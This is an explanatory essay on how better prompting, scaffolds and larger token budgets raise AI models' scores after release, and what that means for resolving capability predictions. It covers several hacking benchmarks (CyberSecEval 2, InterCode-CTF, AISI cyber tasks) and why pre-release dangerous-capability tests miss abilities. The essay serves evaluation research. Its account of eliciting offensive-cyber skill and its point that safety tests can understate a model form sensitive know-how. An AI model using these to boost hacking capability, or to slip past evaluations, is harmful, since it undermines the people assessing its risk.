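# How capability gains after release affect the scoring of predictions about AI models

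## What does it mean to predict a model's capability, and why can the answer change after release?

A capability prediction is a claim about what an AI model will be able to do, made before anyone can test it. It usually includes a test and a number. For example, someone might predict that a company's next model will solve at least half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks drawn from real software projects. Once the model is released, someone runs the test and compares the score with the prediction.

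But the score depends on how the tester uses the model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites two results from Pimpale and colleagues for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified: 33% when testers put little work into getting it to perform well, and 62.2% when they put in a lot. If only the low result is available at release and the high one appears months later, a prediction that the model would score at least 50% goes from wrong to right even though the model hasn't changed.

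### From weights to a score

A language model is a large network of simple processing units. Its *weights* are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on others, and training adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of training. Developers first train the network on enormous amounts of text and other data to produce a *base model*. They then use *post-training* to teach the model to follow instructions, reason or use tools. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a narrower set of examples, such as radiology images. Developers use it during post-training, and outsiders can apply it later if they have access to the weights or if the developer offers it as a service.

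Any test of a language model involves more than its weights. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, point out that the core of a language model only turns a list of tokens (fragments of words) into a score for each token that might come next. Splitting the text into tokens, choosing among the candidates and wording the question all happen outside that core. They therefore identify the model with its weights and architecture, and treat everything else as background conditions of the test. They admit that this choice is largely a convention, but it is useful for scoring predictions because it separates the thing being predicted from the conditions under which it is measured.

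The *prompt* is the text that the tester gives the model. *Tools* are things the model can operate, such as a web search or a command line. A *scaffold* is the program around the model that gives it tools, feeds back the results and lets it act in many steps. Starace compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require browsing, reading files and reasoning. In the simplest scaffold, the model alternates between thinking and acting. In the second, it writes a plan and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The third splits the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the same model is used for all three roles. One model's accuracy differed by as much as 28 percentage points between scaffolds, but the simplest scaffold also had different web tools from the other two, which may account for some of the difference.

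Capability also depends on the *budget per task*, which is how much computation, time or money the model may spend on each problem and how many attempts it gets. Testers write *pass@1* for success on a single attempt and *pass@k* for success on at least one of k attempts. Budget matters more than it used to because models now reason at length before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that their effective capabilities can improve after development just by allocating more computation to each answer.

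*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its best performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools, generating several answers and picking the best, using scaffolds, and having copies of a model criticise each other. Fine-tuning also counts as elicitation when a tester uses it to bring out an ability. A *capability* is what the model can do when used in some way, whether or not anyone has found that way yet.

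A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Harding and Sharadin warn that a benchmark never quite captures the ability people care about, so a prediction about SWE-bench Verified is not quite a prediction about "coding". Some measures are meant to be more general. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%. The horizon depends heavily on the rate chosen. For the best systems of 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a horizon of just over two hours at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%.

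*Resolution* is the decision about how a predicted question turned out. If the forecaster gave a probability, a common way to grade it is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gave an 80% chance that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would solve at least half of SWE-bench Verified. The forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the question is resolved on the 62.2% result, but (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is resolved on the 33% result. The second score is sixteen times as high, and worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to every question. A forecaster's *track record* is made up of many such scores, so weak tests can distort it.

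One remedy is to write the *elicitation terms* into the prediction: which version of the model, which tools and scaffold, how many attempts, what budget, and whether fine-tuning is allowed. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a claim about a model's capabilities without these details is only a claim about one testing configuration. The published results that a resolver might use often omit them. Gringras and Salahshoor audited academic evaluations of language models and found that only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave the date of testing, and 21.2% of those on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

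### Notation

Let S(m, e, b) be the score of model m on a fixed benchmark under elicitation method e and budget b. The method consists of the prompt, tools, scaffold, and any fine-tuning the tester applies. Raising the budget is also a form of elicitation, but budget is a separate argument because a prediction may well fix the budget and leave the method open.

Let E(t) be the set of methods known by time t. The best score known at that time is then

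B(t) = the maximum of S(m, e, b) over all e in E(t).

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case that shows both kinds of change. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting security flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws known as buffer overflows. With a scaffold from a later project, Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. The rise from 5% to 71% is mainly due to a change in e, while the further rise to 100% is due to a change in b, with the scaffold unchanged.

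For a fixed model, benchmark and budget, B(t) can only rise or stay level. People do not forget published methods, so E(t) only grows, and adding methods to it cannot lower the maximum. A new scaffold that does worse than the old one leaves B(t) unchanged.

This holds for true scores, but measured scores include random error, and taking the maximum favors scores that the error raised. Suppose ten methods are equally good and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points above the true score on average. The best recorded result can therefore rise without any method being better, and can fall when someone repeats the winning run. This is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of small late gains, but not of a jump from 5% to 71%.

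The *release score* is the measured value of B(t) on the day the model comes out, and a *later score* is its value at a stated time afterwards. The ceiling, C, is the highest score that any permitted method would give, whether or not anyone has discovered that method. The *elicitation gap* at time t is C − B(t). Nobody can measure this gap directly because nobody knows C, but if a later score is accurate, the gap at release was at least as large as the rise since then.

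The word "permitted" is needed because without limits on e and b the ceiling is trivial, since a prompt could contain the answer. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a model that is told to output 57 whatever the question, and is then asked for 23 + 34. Its answer is correct but isn't evidence that it can add. They also imagine a program that picks every token at random. Given enough attempts, it would pass any test that has a written answer, so k needs a limit too. On their own account, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They attribute a simpler account to most practitioners, that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. The simpler account is enough for scoring predictions, provided that the rules exclude memorised answers, leaked solutions and luck.

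### Why "it can" and "it cannot" behave differently

Saying that the model can score at least x means that S(m, e, b) ≥ x for some permitted method e, so one sound success proves it. Saying that the model cannot score x means that no permitted method would reach x, including methods nobody has invented yet. Failed attempts can't prove this, however many there are, because they show only that the methods tried did not work.

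Early users of OpenAI's GPT-3 found that its performance depended on the prompt. The blog post *GPT-3* (2020) states that when the model fails at a task, the failure proves only that the prompt did not work. Kevin Lacker, for example, had found that the model would give serious answers to absurd questions, such as saying that the sun has one eye. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI then added an opening passage saying that the AI replies "yo be real" to nonsense, with two examples. A companion post, *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, extended that prompt with more examples and tried it on 15 nonsense questions, of which the model caught 14. The model also rejected 7 of 36 sensible questions, but 5 of those 7 were unanswerable, such as one asking for the password to somebody's email account. During the test, it dismissed a question about how hard drives work. Both of the prompt's examples beginning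 with "How" were nonsense, and after two sensible ones were added, the model answered correctly. Changing the prompt during this informal test would be a serious flaw in an estimate of average performance, but the test is adequate evidence against the claim that GPT-3 cannot tell sense from nonsense.

Writers on AI safety have since made the same point about dangerous abilities, where people want to show that a model lacks the ability. Barnett and Thiergart hold that a success "conclusively establishes" a capability, but that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything a model can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that there will always be some way to improve performance, so elicitation has no clear end point. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests cannot yet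 rule out a given harmful capability.

*We need a science of evals*, a post by the testing group Apollo Research, raises the concern that a better technique may overturn any negative result. One commenter objected that policy doesn't need proof of absence and can rely on positive demonstrations. The commenter argued that airplanes are safe because engineers know the conditions they will fly in, and nobody has to prove that no dangerous condition exists. The authors replied that people will read "we ran all the tests and found nothing" as evidence of absence whether or not testers intend it. For predictions, the reply seems stronger than the objection, because a question with a closing date must be resolved, and the resolver will answer "no" if no success has appeared by then.

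When testers fail to get a model to do a task, their failure is still some evidence that it can't. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely they were to succeed if the model had the ability. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do a task. If the testers had a 90% chance of finding a working method, assuming one exists, their failure should lower that estimate to about 9%. If they spent an afternoon on it and had a 20% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 44%. But the chance of finding a working method is itself a guess, and the GPT-4 Turbo case suggests that the guess can be far too high.

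An open-ended prediction that a model can do something may be confirmed years later, and until then it is neither confirmed nor refuted. A prediction that the model cannot do it may be refuted just as late and can never be finally confirmed. Specifying a deadline and how the model will be elicited makes it possible to settle either prediction. For example, "No one will publish a score above 50% with this scaffold, on one attempt per problem, by the end of June" can be permanently confirmed, though it is a narrower claim than most people have in mind when they say that a model cannot do something.

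### Three reasons why a published score moves

Better elicitation is only one possible reason for a model's published score to change after release. When it is the reason, e or b has changed but the weights and the test have not, so the new score is evidence about an ability the model already had at release.

A second possibility is that the developer has changed the model but kept its name. Developers update released systems, often by further fine-tuning, so a product name may refer to different weights in different months. In the notation, m has become m′. The argument that B(t) never falls then no longer applies, and a score may drop as well as rise. Testers guard against such changes by requesting a dated snapshot, a frozen version with its own identifier. Starace did so where the provider allowed it, but could identify Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview only by its preview name.

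The remaining cause is a corrected measurement. The model and the method have not changed, but S was wrong because the scoring rule rejected good answers or a software fault spoiled some of the runs. Starace encountered such a software fault, which mainly affected the two more structured scaffolds when they ran Anthropic's models. Leaving out the affected runs widened the gap between the best and worst scaffold for Claude Opus 4.7 from 14 points to 28 on GAIA's harder level, but narrowed it from 13 points to 3 on the easier level.

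Telling these causes apart takes some investigation. Harding and Sharadin describe a case in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between two updates. The apparent decline came from the scoring method, which did not account for a superficial change in how the new version formatted its code.

Fine-tuning also blurs the first distinction, because it changes the weights and so, strictly speaking, makes a new model. By convention, we count the extra training as part of e when a tester fine-tunes m for a test, and we say m has changed when the developer ships new weights under the old name. Harding and Sharadin think very elaborate scaffolds are also better seen as making a new model.

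## How much more can a released model do once people learn to use it?

Measured gains from better elicitation on unchanged models range from undetectable to more than 60 percentage points. Most of the large gains followed a crude first test or a small budget, so how much a release score might still rise depends a good deal on how testers obtained it.

### Step-by-step prompting

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, people usually gave it a task by showing it a few solved examples and then the new question. This worked poorly on problems that take several steps. Prompted this way, a later version of GPT-3, text-davinci-002, got 15.6% right on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) rewrote the examples so that each one showed the arithmetic before the answer. The model then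 wrote out its own working and got 46.9% right. With the same eight worked examples, PaLM, a larger model from Google, improved from 17.9% to 56.9%.

Wei and colleagues also tested why worked examples helped, using Google's LaMDA, which scored 6.5% with ordinary examples and 14.3% with worked ones. LaMDA scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots in place of the working, so the extra tokens did not help by themselves. It scored 6.1% when it gave the answer before the working.

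A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that a model could do without the examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let text-davinci-002 write its reasoning, and then prompted it again for the final answer. Accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of multi-step arithmetic problems. The gain depended on the wording, since on MultiArith "Let's think" gave 57.5% and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%. The largest of the original GPT-3 models also improved sharply, about two years after people had started using it.

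The best known score rose by less than the jump from 17.7% to 78.7% suggests, because text-davinci-002 already got 33.8% on MultiArith when given eight ordinary solved examples. On some other tests, the early score was low probably because the first prompt led the model to answer in the wrong form. One of these tests asks whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips. The model scored 12.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Changing only the words that asked for the final answer raised this to 53.8%, without any step-by-step reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, step-by-step prompting raised the score by 42 points with one wording of the request for a final answer and lowered it by 2 with another.

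It also matters whether a prediction allows fine-tuning. In 2021 another team fine-tuned GPT-3 on math problems and added a second model to check its answers, which brought its score on GSM8K to 55%. Step-by-step prompting later tripled the score GPT-3 got with prompting alone, but did not beat the 55%.

Small models gained nothing from worked examples. When Wei and colleagues gave some to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters (or weights), its score on GSM8K fell from 4.0% to 2.4%. The result depended on who wrote the prompt in another case. In early experiments on reversing a list of five items, two of the researchers could not write worked examples that got a model to do it, but a third wrote some that let the model do it perfectly.

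### Gains measured in training compute

A rise of 30 points on word problems and a rise of 30 points on general knowledge may not be equally impressive, which makes techniques hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted the gains into a common unit. They asked how much more computation a developer would have to spend on training to get the same improvement without the technique, and called the answer the *compute-equivalent gain*. The calculation has four steps:

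1. Train a model with an amount of computation C and measure its score, p, without the technique.
2. Measure the score, p*, of a model trained with the same C, this time with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation at which a model without the technique would reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Each model should be trained as efficiently as possible, so that C and C′ are the least computation that would reach those scores.

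Step-by-step prompting is a good example. Google trained PaLM in several sizes on the same amount of text, so the training computation is proportional to the size. The 62-billion-parameter version scored 29.9% on GSM8K with worked examples, while the 540-billion-parameter version scored only 17.9% with ordinary examples. The technique therefore helped more than increasing the training computation by a factor of 540/62, or about 9. How much more is unknown, because there was no larger PaLM to compare. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on results that others had published, so many of the figures in their paper are lower bounds of this kind.

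They sorted the techniques into five types. The table gives one example of each, with the cost of any fine-tuning as a share of the original training cost and the cost of running the model as a multiple of the usual cost.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Teaching a small model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on math and factual questions | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
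| Prompting | Step-by-step prompting | About 9 or more on several benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent program called LATS | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Solution choice | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a math benchmark | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Data | Training a small model on explanations written by a larger one | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

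Most of the techniques were worth more than a 5-fold increase in training computation, and many were worth more than a 20-fold increase. The research group Epoch AI summarizes the result as gains worth 5 to 20 times more training computation at less than 1% of the cost. The 1% covers fine-tuning but not the extra cost of running the model, which can be large. A few techniques also took more than 1% to set up. For example, fine-tuning on a carefully cleaned set of scientific and mathematical texts took about 10% of the original training computation.

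If the computation used to train leading models grows fourfold a year, a technique with a gain of 9 moves an existing model about 19 months ahead on a trend extrapolated from training computation. This applies only to the benchmarks where the technique works.

But the gains are often narrow. The small tool-using model in the first row had access to a translation system and still did not improve much at translation. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from the papers that introduced each technique, and inventors tend to report the benchmarks on which their invention does well. So I expect the typical gain on an arbitrary benchmark to be lower than the headline gain, even though many of the individual figures are lower bounds. Davidson and colleagues did find smaller gains from step-by-step prompting on more recent models. They could not tell how large the combined gain from several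 techniques would be, and they left out tasks that a model can't do at all without the technique, where the ratio has no meaning.

### GPT-4 before and after OpenAI's post-training

In March 2024, METR ran experiments with a series of agents it had built on GPT-4. It gave each agent the same 195 tasks, which included programming puzzles, repairs to faulty servers, beginner-level hacking and questions that required web browsing. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop the agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and scores had stopped rising by that point.

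The GPT-4 base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks in a basic scaffold. The post-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30% in the same scaffold. METR then put considerable effort into improving the scaffold, adding tools for editing files, browsing and structured reasoning. It also had the agent generate eight possible actions at every step, and a second model, trained on almost 9,000 human ratings, chose among them. Together, these changes raised the score to 38%.

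OpenAI's post-training therefore raised the score about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold, and METR's own work raised it much less. The gain from METR's work was not statistically significant. Each of the two scores has a margin of error of 6 points, so if the errors are independent, the gain is 8 points, give or take about 8. That is consistent with anything from no gain to a gain of 16 points, which would matter to many predictions.

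Developers do most post-training before release, so a release score already includes most of its effect. The 30% figure, though, comes from an update released three months after GPT-4's launch, so it bears on predictions about GPT-4 only if the updated version counts as the same model. The large first step is mainly a reason not to judge a model by its base version.

METR's figures may be too high because it spent only a day or two on prompting the base model and favored tasks on which it expected these agents to differ. They may also be too low, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, without access to the weights, and left several obvious techniques untried. METR also noted that dangerous abilities may be further from what OpenAI had trained the model to do, which would leave more room to improve them.

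### Two hacking tests with low early scores

In April 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, the benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo later went from 5% to 71%. In its buffer overflow tests, the model gets a small program and must find an input that makes the program print a score it could not normally reach. Meta's researchers concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defense. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model had to reply with only the final input, so it could not reason in writing, run the program or try again after a near miss.

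Their scaffold, Naptime, gave the model room to reason, a tool for browsing the code, a Python interpreter and a debugger, with up to 16 steps per attempt. They published the results in June, two months after Meta's. When they re-ran Meta's original prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 2%, so a change in the model can't explain the rise to 71%. Luck over repeated attempts can't explain it either, because the original prompt reached only 20% in 20 attempts, all of it partial credit.

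Weaker models gained much less from the same scaffold. With Naptime, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4% on one attempt and 21% over 20 attempts, compared with 19% over 20 attempts with the original prompt. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reached only 26% in 20 attempts, but 72% after Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

A second group of tests, on other kinds of memory error, shows how a corrected measurement can look like better elicitation. The best score in Meta's paper was 24%, and GPT-4 Turbo, which had scored 16% there, now reached 76% in 20 attempts. But Glazunov and Brand had added a tool that detects crashes more reliably, which alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score with the original prompt to 32%. They also found and removed an unintended easy solution in some of the programs. On the repaired test, with the crash detector in both cases, GPT-4 Turbo scored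 26% with the original prompt and 32% with Naptime on one attempt, and 32% and 55% over 20 attempts. These gains from Naptime are far smaller than the headline rise from 24% to 76%. Glazunov and Brand also partly agreed with Meta about real-world use, since they thought models needed substantial progress before they could do much for working security researchers.

The other case is InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text called a flag. GPT-4 solved 40% of them in the benchmark's original 2023 paper. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 29% of a reduced set. That December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reached 95% in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024). They used fairly ordinary methods: more tools, more turns,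 a prompt to reason before each action, and several attempts.

The models had changed too. The 95% came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the newer o1-preview writing the plans, so it is weak evidence of what Gemini 1.0 could have done. The team had also dropped 15 puzzles, most of which needed web pages that were no longer available. When the team re-ran the original method, GPT-4 again solved 40 puzzles, which was now 47% of the remaining set.

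A fairer comparison uses only GPT-4o. With the original method, it solved 26 of the 85 remaining puzzles (30%) in one attempt and 43 (50%) in ten. With the new scaffold, and with GPT-4o also writing the plans, it solved 79 (92%) in five attempts. At least 40 points of the gain therefore came from something other than repeated attempts. Turtayev and colleagues also removed the extra software, the planning step and the longer turn limit one at a time. The score stayed at 90% or above each time, so none of the three was essential on its own.

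Some of the success may have come from memorized flags. Agents occasionally submitted flags that belonged to other puzzles, and when the team told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got 9 right, though 7 of those puzzles may have been easy. Memorized flags would also have helped the original method, so they probably explain less of the gain than of the final score, but Turtayev and colleagues could not settle the matter.

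In both cases, the researchers picked a published result that looked too low and tried to beat it. The two cases are therefore good evidence that a low score can be badly wrong, but not of how wrong a typical score is.

### Has the gap shrunk?

Developers now do much of the work that users once did to get better results from a model. Leading models reason before answering without being asked, and companies build scaffolds around their own models, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. If simple scaffolds still left a lot of ability unused, models should do much better in those products than in simple scaffolds.

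In February 2026, METR tested whether running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex gave them longer time horizons than the setups it had used before. It had previously measured Opus 4.5 with ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It had measured GPT-5 with Triframe, in which copies of the model give advice, propose actions and rate them. To see whether the differences could be due to chance, METR resampled its results at random many times and recalculated the horizons. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is nearly a tie, while Codex came out ahead of Triframe in only 14.5%.

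METR also checked its setup for faults. It found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and re-scored them. It quadrupled the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, from 8 million to 32 million, and the horizon barely changed. Some doubts remain because people normally use both products interactively, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help when there was no user to reply. METR did not test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had tuned for Codex, though it doubted that this version would more than double the horizon. Even a gain somewhat short of double would change the outcome of many predictions.

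However, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that GPT-5.4 models scored higher in Codex than in a scaffold that offered only a command line. Epoch AI also reported an improvement after February 12, 2026, when it replaced the scaffold, test environments and token limits it used for SWE-bench Verified and re-tested key models. The changelog on its *SWE-bench Verified* page says that performance improved significantly but gives no before-and-after figures. Any of the three changes could have caused the improvement, and a gain from repaired environments would count as a corrected measurement rather than better elicitation.

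Epoch AI's new scaffold is itself a simple loop with a command line and file-editing tools, so its result does not contradict METR's. Simple scaffolds vary in quality, and a more elaborate product may improve little on a good one.

### Larger token budgets

The strongest evidence for a large gap in 2026 comes from tests that let models work for longer. In March, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular ran models on private hacking tasks with far larger token budgets than usual. According to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and had the models condense their earlier work so that they would not run out of context. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage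 points. Models released before November 2025 gained less from the extra tokens than newer ones did.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended this to other subjects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with the same simple scaffold throughout and token budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. Scores kept rising well past the usual budget on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), TerminalBench (command-line work) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions), but leveled off within it on HealthBench (medical conversations). AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running its code.

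The tests were also generous in letting a model submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, which made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, where an attacker often knows when an attack has worked, but someone who asks a model a hard chemistry question usually has no such signal. A prediction about exam scores would also normally assume a single answer. McFadyen and colleagues therefore ran the models without feedback as well, and repeated submission still helped.

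Models can complete much longer hacking tasks when given more tokens. *More compute, more capability* (AISI, 2026) estimated models' time horizons on these tasks, meaning the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier found that horizons on these tasks doubled every 4.7 months when measured at the smaller budget. At that rate, a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months.

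AISI thinks the reason is that longer tasks need more tokens. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, the fewest tokens that any agent needed rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a time horizon.

These gains don't require new methods. In the March tests, an attempt with AISI's budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, but a full evaluation needs many tasks and several attempts at each. As tokens get cheaper, more testers will be able to afford such budgets, and the published scores of existing models will rise.

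### How these findings fit together

METR's 2026 comparison changed the method (e in the previous section's notation) when the budget (b) was already generous, and found little gain. AISI mostly changed the budget and found a large gain. Epoch AI changed both. The early studies of prompting and hacking also changed the method, but they started from methods that gave the model no chance to reason or use tools. Few careful testers would start with such methods now, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two very different scores on SWE-bench Verified show that large differences in effort persisted after 2022.

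METR saw almost no change for Opus 4.5 between 8 million and 32 million tokens, while AISI saw new successes between 10 million and 50 million. Differences between the tasks may explain this. In AISI's hacking tests, the agent can check whether it has found the flag and keep going until it does. An agent that writes software may stop once its work appears complete, however many tokens are left. AISI cited METR's results as a sign that gains at high token budgets may not hold for all software tasks.

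I think the part of the gap due to poor prompts and scaffolds has shrunk for coding and similar work, where developers put in the most effort, and the part due to small budgets has grown, though neither trend is certain. None of these studies measured the trends directly, which would require testing several generations of models at release and again a year later, each time with the best methods then known.

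A bad scaffold can still make a model seem much less capable than it is. In METR's 2024 study, two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's own basic scaffold with the same model, and Starace also found large differences between scaffolds on GAIA. These differences show how much a poor choice of scaffold can lower a model's score, but not that any other scaffold would beat the best one tested.

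Better elicitation also tends to help stronger models more. Worked examples did nothing for small versions of GPT-3, Naptime did little for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and large token budgets helped the older models AISI tested less than the newer ones. Testing with weak elicitation therefore makes models look more alike than they are and progress look slower. AISI found that for models released over the previous year, the trend in hacking horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Predictions about the strongest new models are the most likely to change from wrong to right after release.

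The table lists the main results. Where a single study measured both scores, there is no delay between them, and the early score is the one a tester using the older method would have reported.

| Model | Test | Early score | Later score | Delay | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | GSM8K | 15.6% | 46.9% | None (same study) | Worked examples | Wei and colleagues |
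| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | MultiArith | 17.7% | 78.7% | None (same study) | "Let's think step by step" | Kojima and colleagues |
| GPT-4, base and then June 2023 version | 195 agent tasks | 5% | 30% | Spans the release | OpenAI's post-training, which changed the weights | METR |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 195 agent tasks | 30% | 38% (not significant) | About 9 months after the version's release | More tools, and a choice among eight actions | METR |
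| GPT-4 Turbo | CyberSecEval 2, buffer overflow | 5% | 71% | About 2 months | Written reasoning, tools and up to 16 steps | Glazunov and Brand |
| GPT-4 Turbo | CyberSecEval 2, other memory errors (repaired) | 26% | 32% | None (same study) | Same scaffold, one attempt | Glazunov and Brand |
| Gemini 1.0, then GPT-4o with o1-preview | InterCode-CTF | 29% | 95% | About 9 months | Different models, new scaffold and five attempts | Turtayev and colleagues |
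| GPT-4o | InterCode-CTF | 30% | 92% | None (same study) | New scaffold, and five attempts instead of one | Turtayev and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | METR time horizon | ReAct result | No significant difference | About 3 months after release | Claude Code | METR |
| GPT-5 | METR time horizon | Triframe result | No significant difference | About 6 months after release | Codex | METR |
| Best models in AISI's tests | Hacking tasks, 80% time horizon | About 2 hours | About 14 hours | None (same study) | 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million | AISI |

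## Why do tests before release miss these abilities?

People who test a model before release usually have less time, money and access than the people who use it afterwards. They also rely on prompts and scaffolds that they built for earlier models. All of this lowers scores at release, and a tester who sees a model fail often can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the test failed to bring it out.

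### Short access

GPT-4's testers had six months with the model before its release and found worrying abilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly's (2025) summary of a *Financial Times* report. A test lasting a few days would have missed them. Eight people, a mix of OpenAI staff and outside testers, said that OpenAI had since cut testing time for new models to "just days".

Those sources were anonymous, but METR has said similar things publicly. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's comments on OpenAI's o3 model, which METR tested in a short time and only with simple scaffolds. METR expected more elicitation to raise the scores. In July 2026, some testers still described getting days instead of weeks to test models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They often shared a single connection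 to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage cap.

METR's 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 models shows the limits of a short test. METR ran o1-preview and o1-mini on two sets of tasks, one measuring how well an agent works on its own and the other how well it does AI research. Neither model did better than the best public model METR had tested, but METR said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". The models reasoned and planned well, small changes to the scaffold had raised their scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable when METR's access ended after about ten days.

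The scores therefore reflected how far METR had got by then. Someone using them to settle a prediction that o1-preview would beat the best existing model would have marked the prediction wrong, although METR itself was unsure. A METR researcher later said that scaffolds from outside METR, such as AIDE, had substantially improved o1-preview's coding after release.

Testers with early access may also get a different model from the one released. When METR tested the full o1 later that year, OpenAI supplied an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before the final version. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two governments' AI safety institutes, also say their joint test covered "a version of" o1. In the notation used earlier, a pre-release score may be for m when the released model is m′.

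### Failures that more work could fix

Sometimes a model fails because the test doesn't run properly. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, tested o3 at its high reasoning setting and got answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks in one set. Most of the missing runs had timed out or returned nothing. The model got 82% of its answers right, about 30 of the 37, so it scores about 30% if missing answers count as wrong and 82% if they are left out. The 82% is probably too high, because the model was more accurate on the tasks it answered first, and weaker settings tended to fail the tasks it never answered. ARC Prize decided it could not score the model reliably.

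Agents also fail because they misunderstand their situation. An agent may say that it can't use the internet when it has a browser, or stop to wait for approval from a user who doesn't exist. Such failures are weak evidence of what the model could do after a small change to the prompt. METR has written guidelines that sort these failures by how easily more elicitation would remove them.

| Type of failure | Example | What the tester should do |
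|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent's code cuts off part of the task instructions | Fix it wherever it occurs, including in the final test |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on practice tasks, then accept any failures in the final test |
| Tradeoff | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either treat it as spurious, or fix it on practice tasks and accept what remains |

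A spurious failure has a simple fix that would work on almost any set of tasks. When the model's habits cause the failure, METR adds that an attentive person with no special expertise should be able to spot and correct the mistake, and that the mistake should recur in the same direction. An agent that always assumes tasks are easier than they are meets the second condition, but METR counts the errors as real failures if an agent sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens an approach will use.

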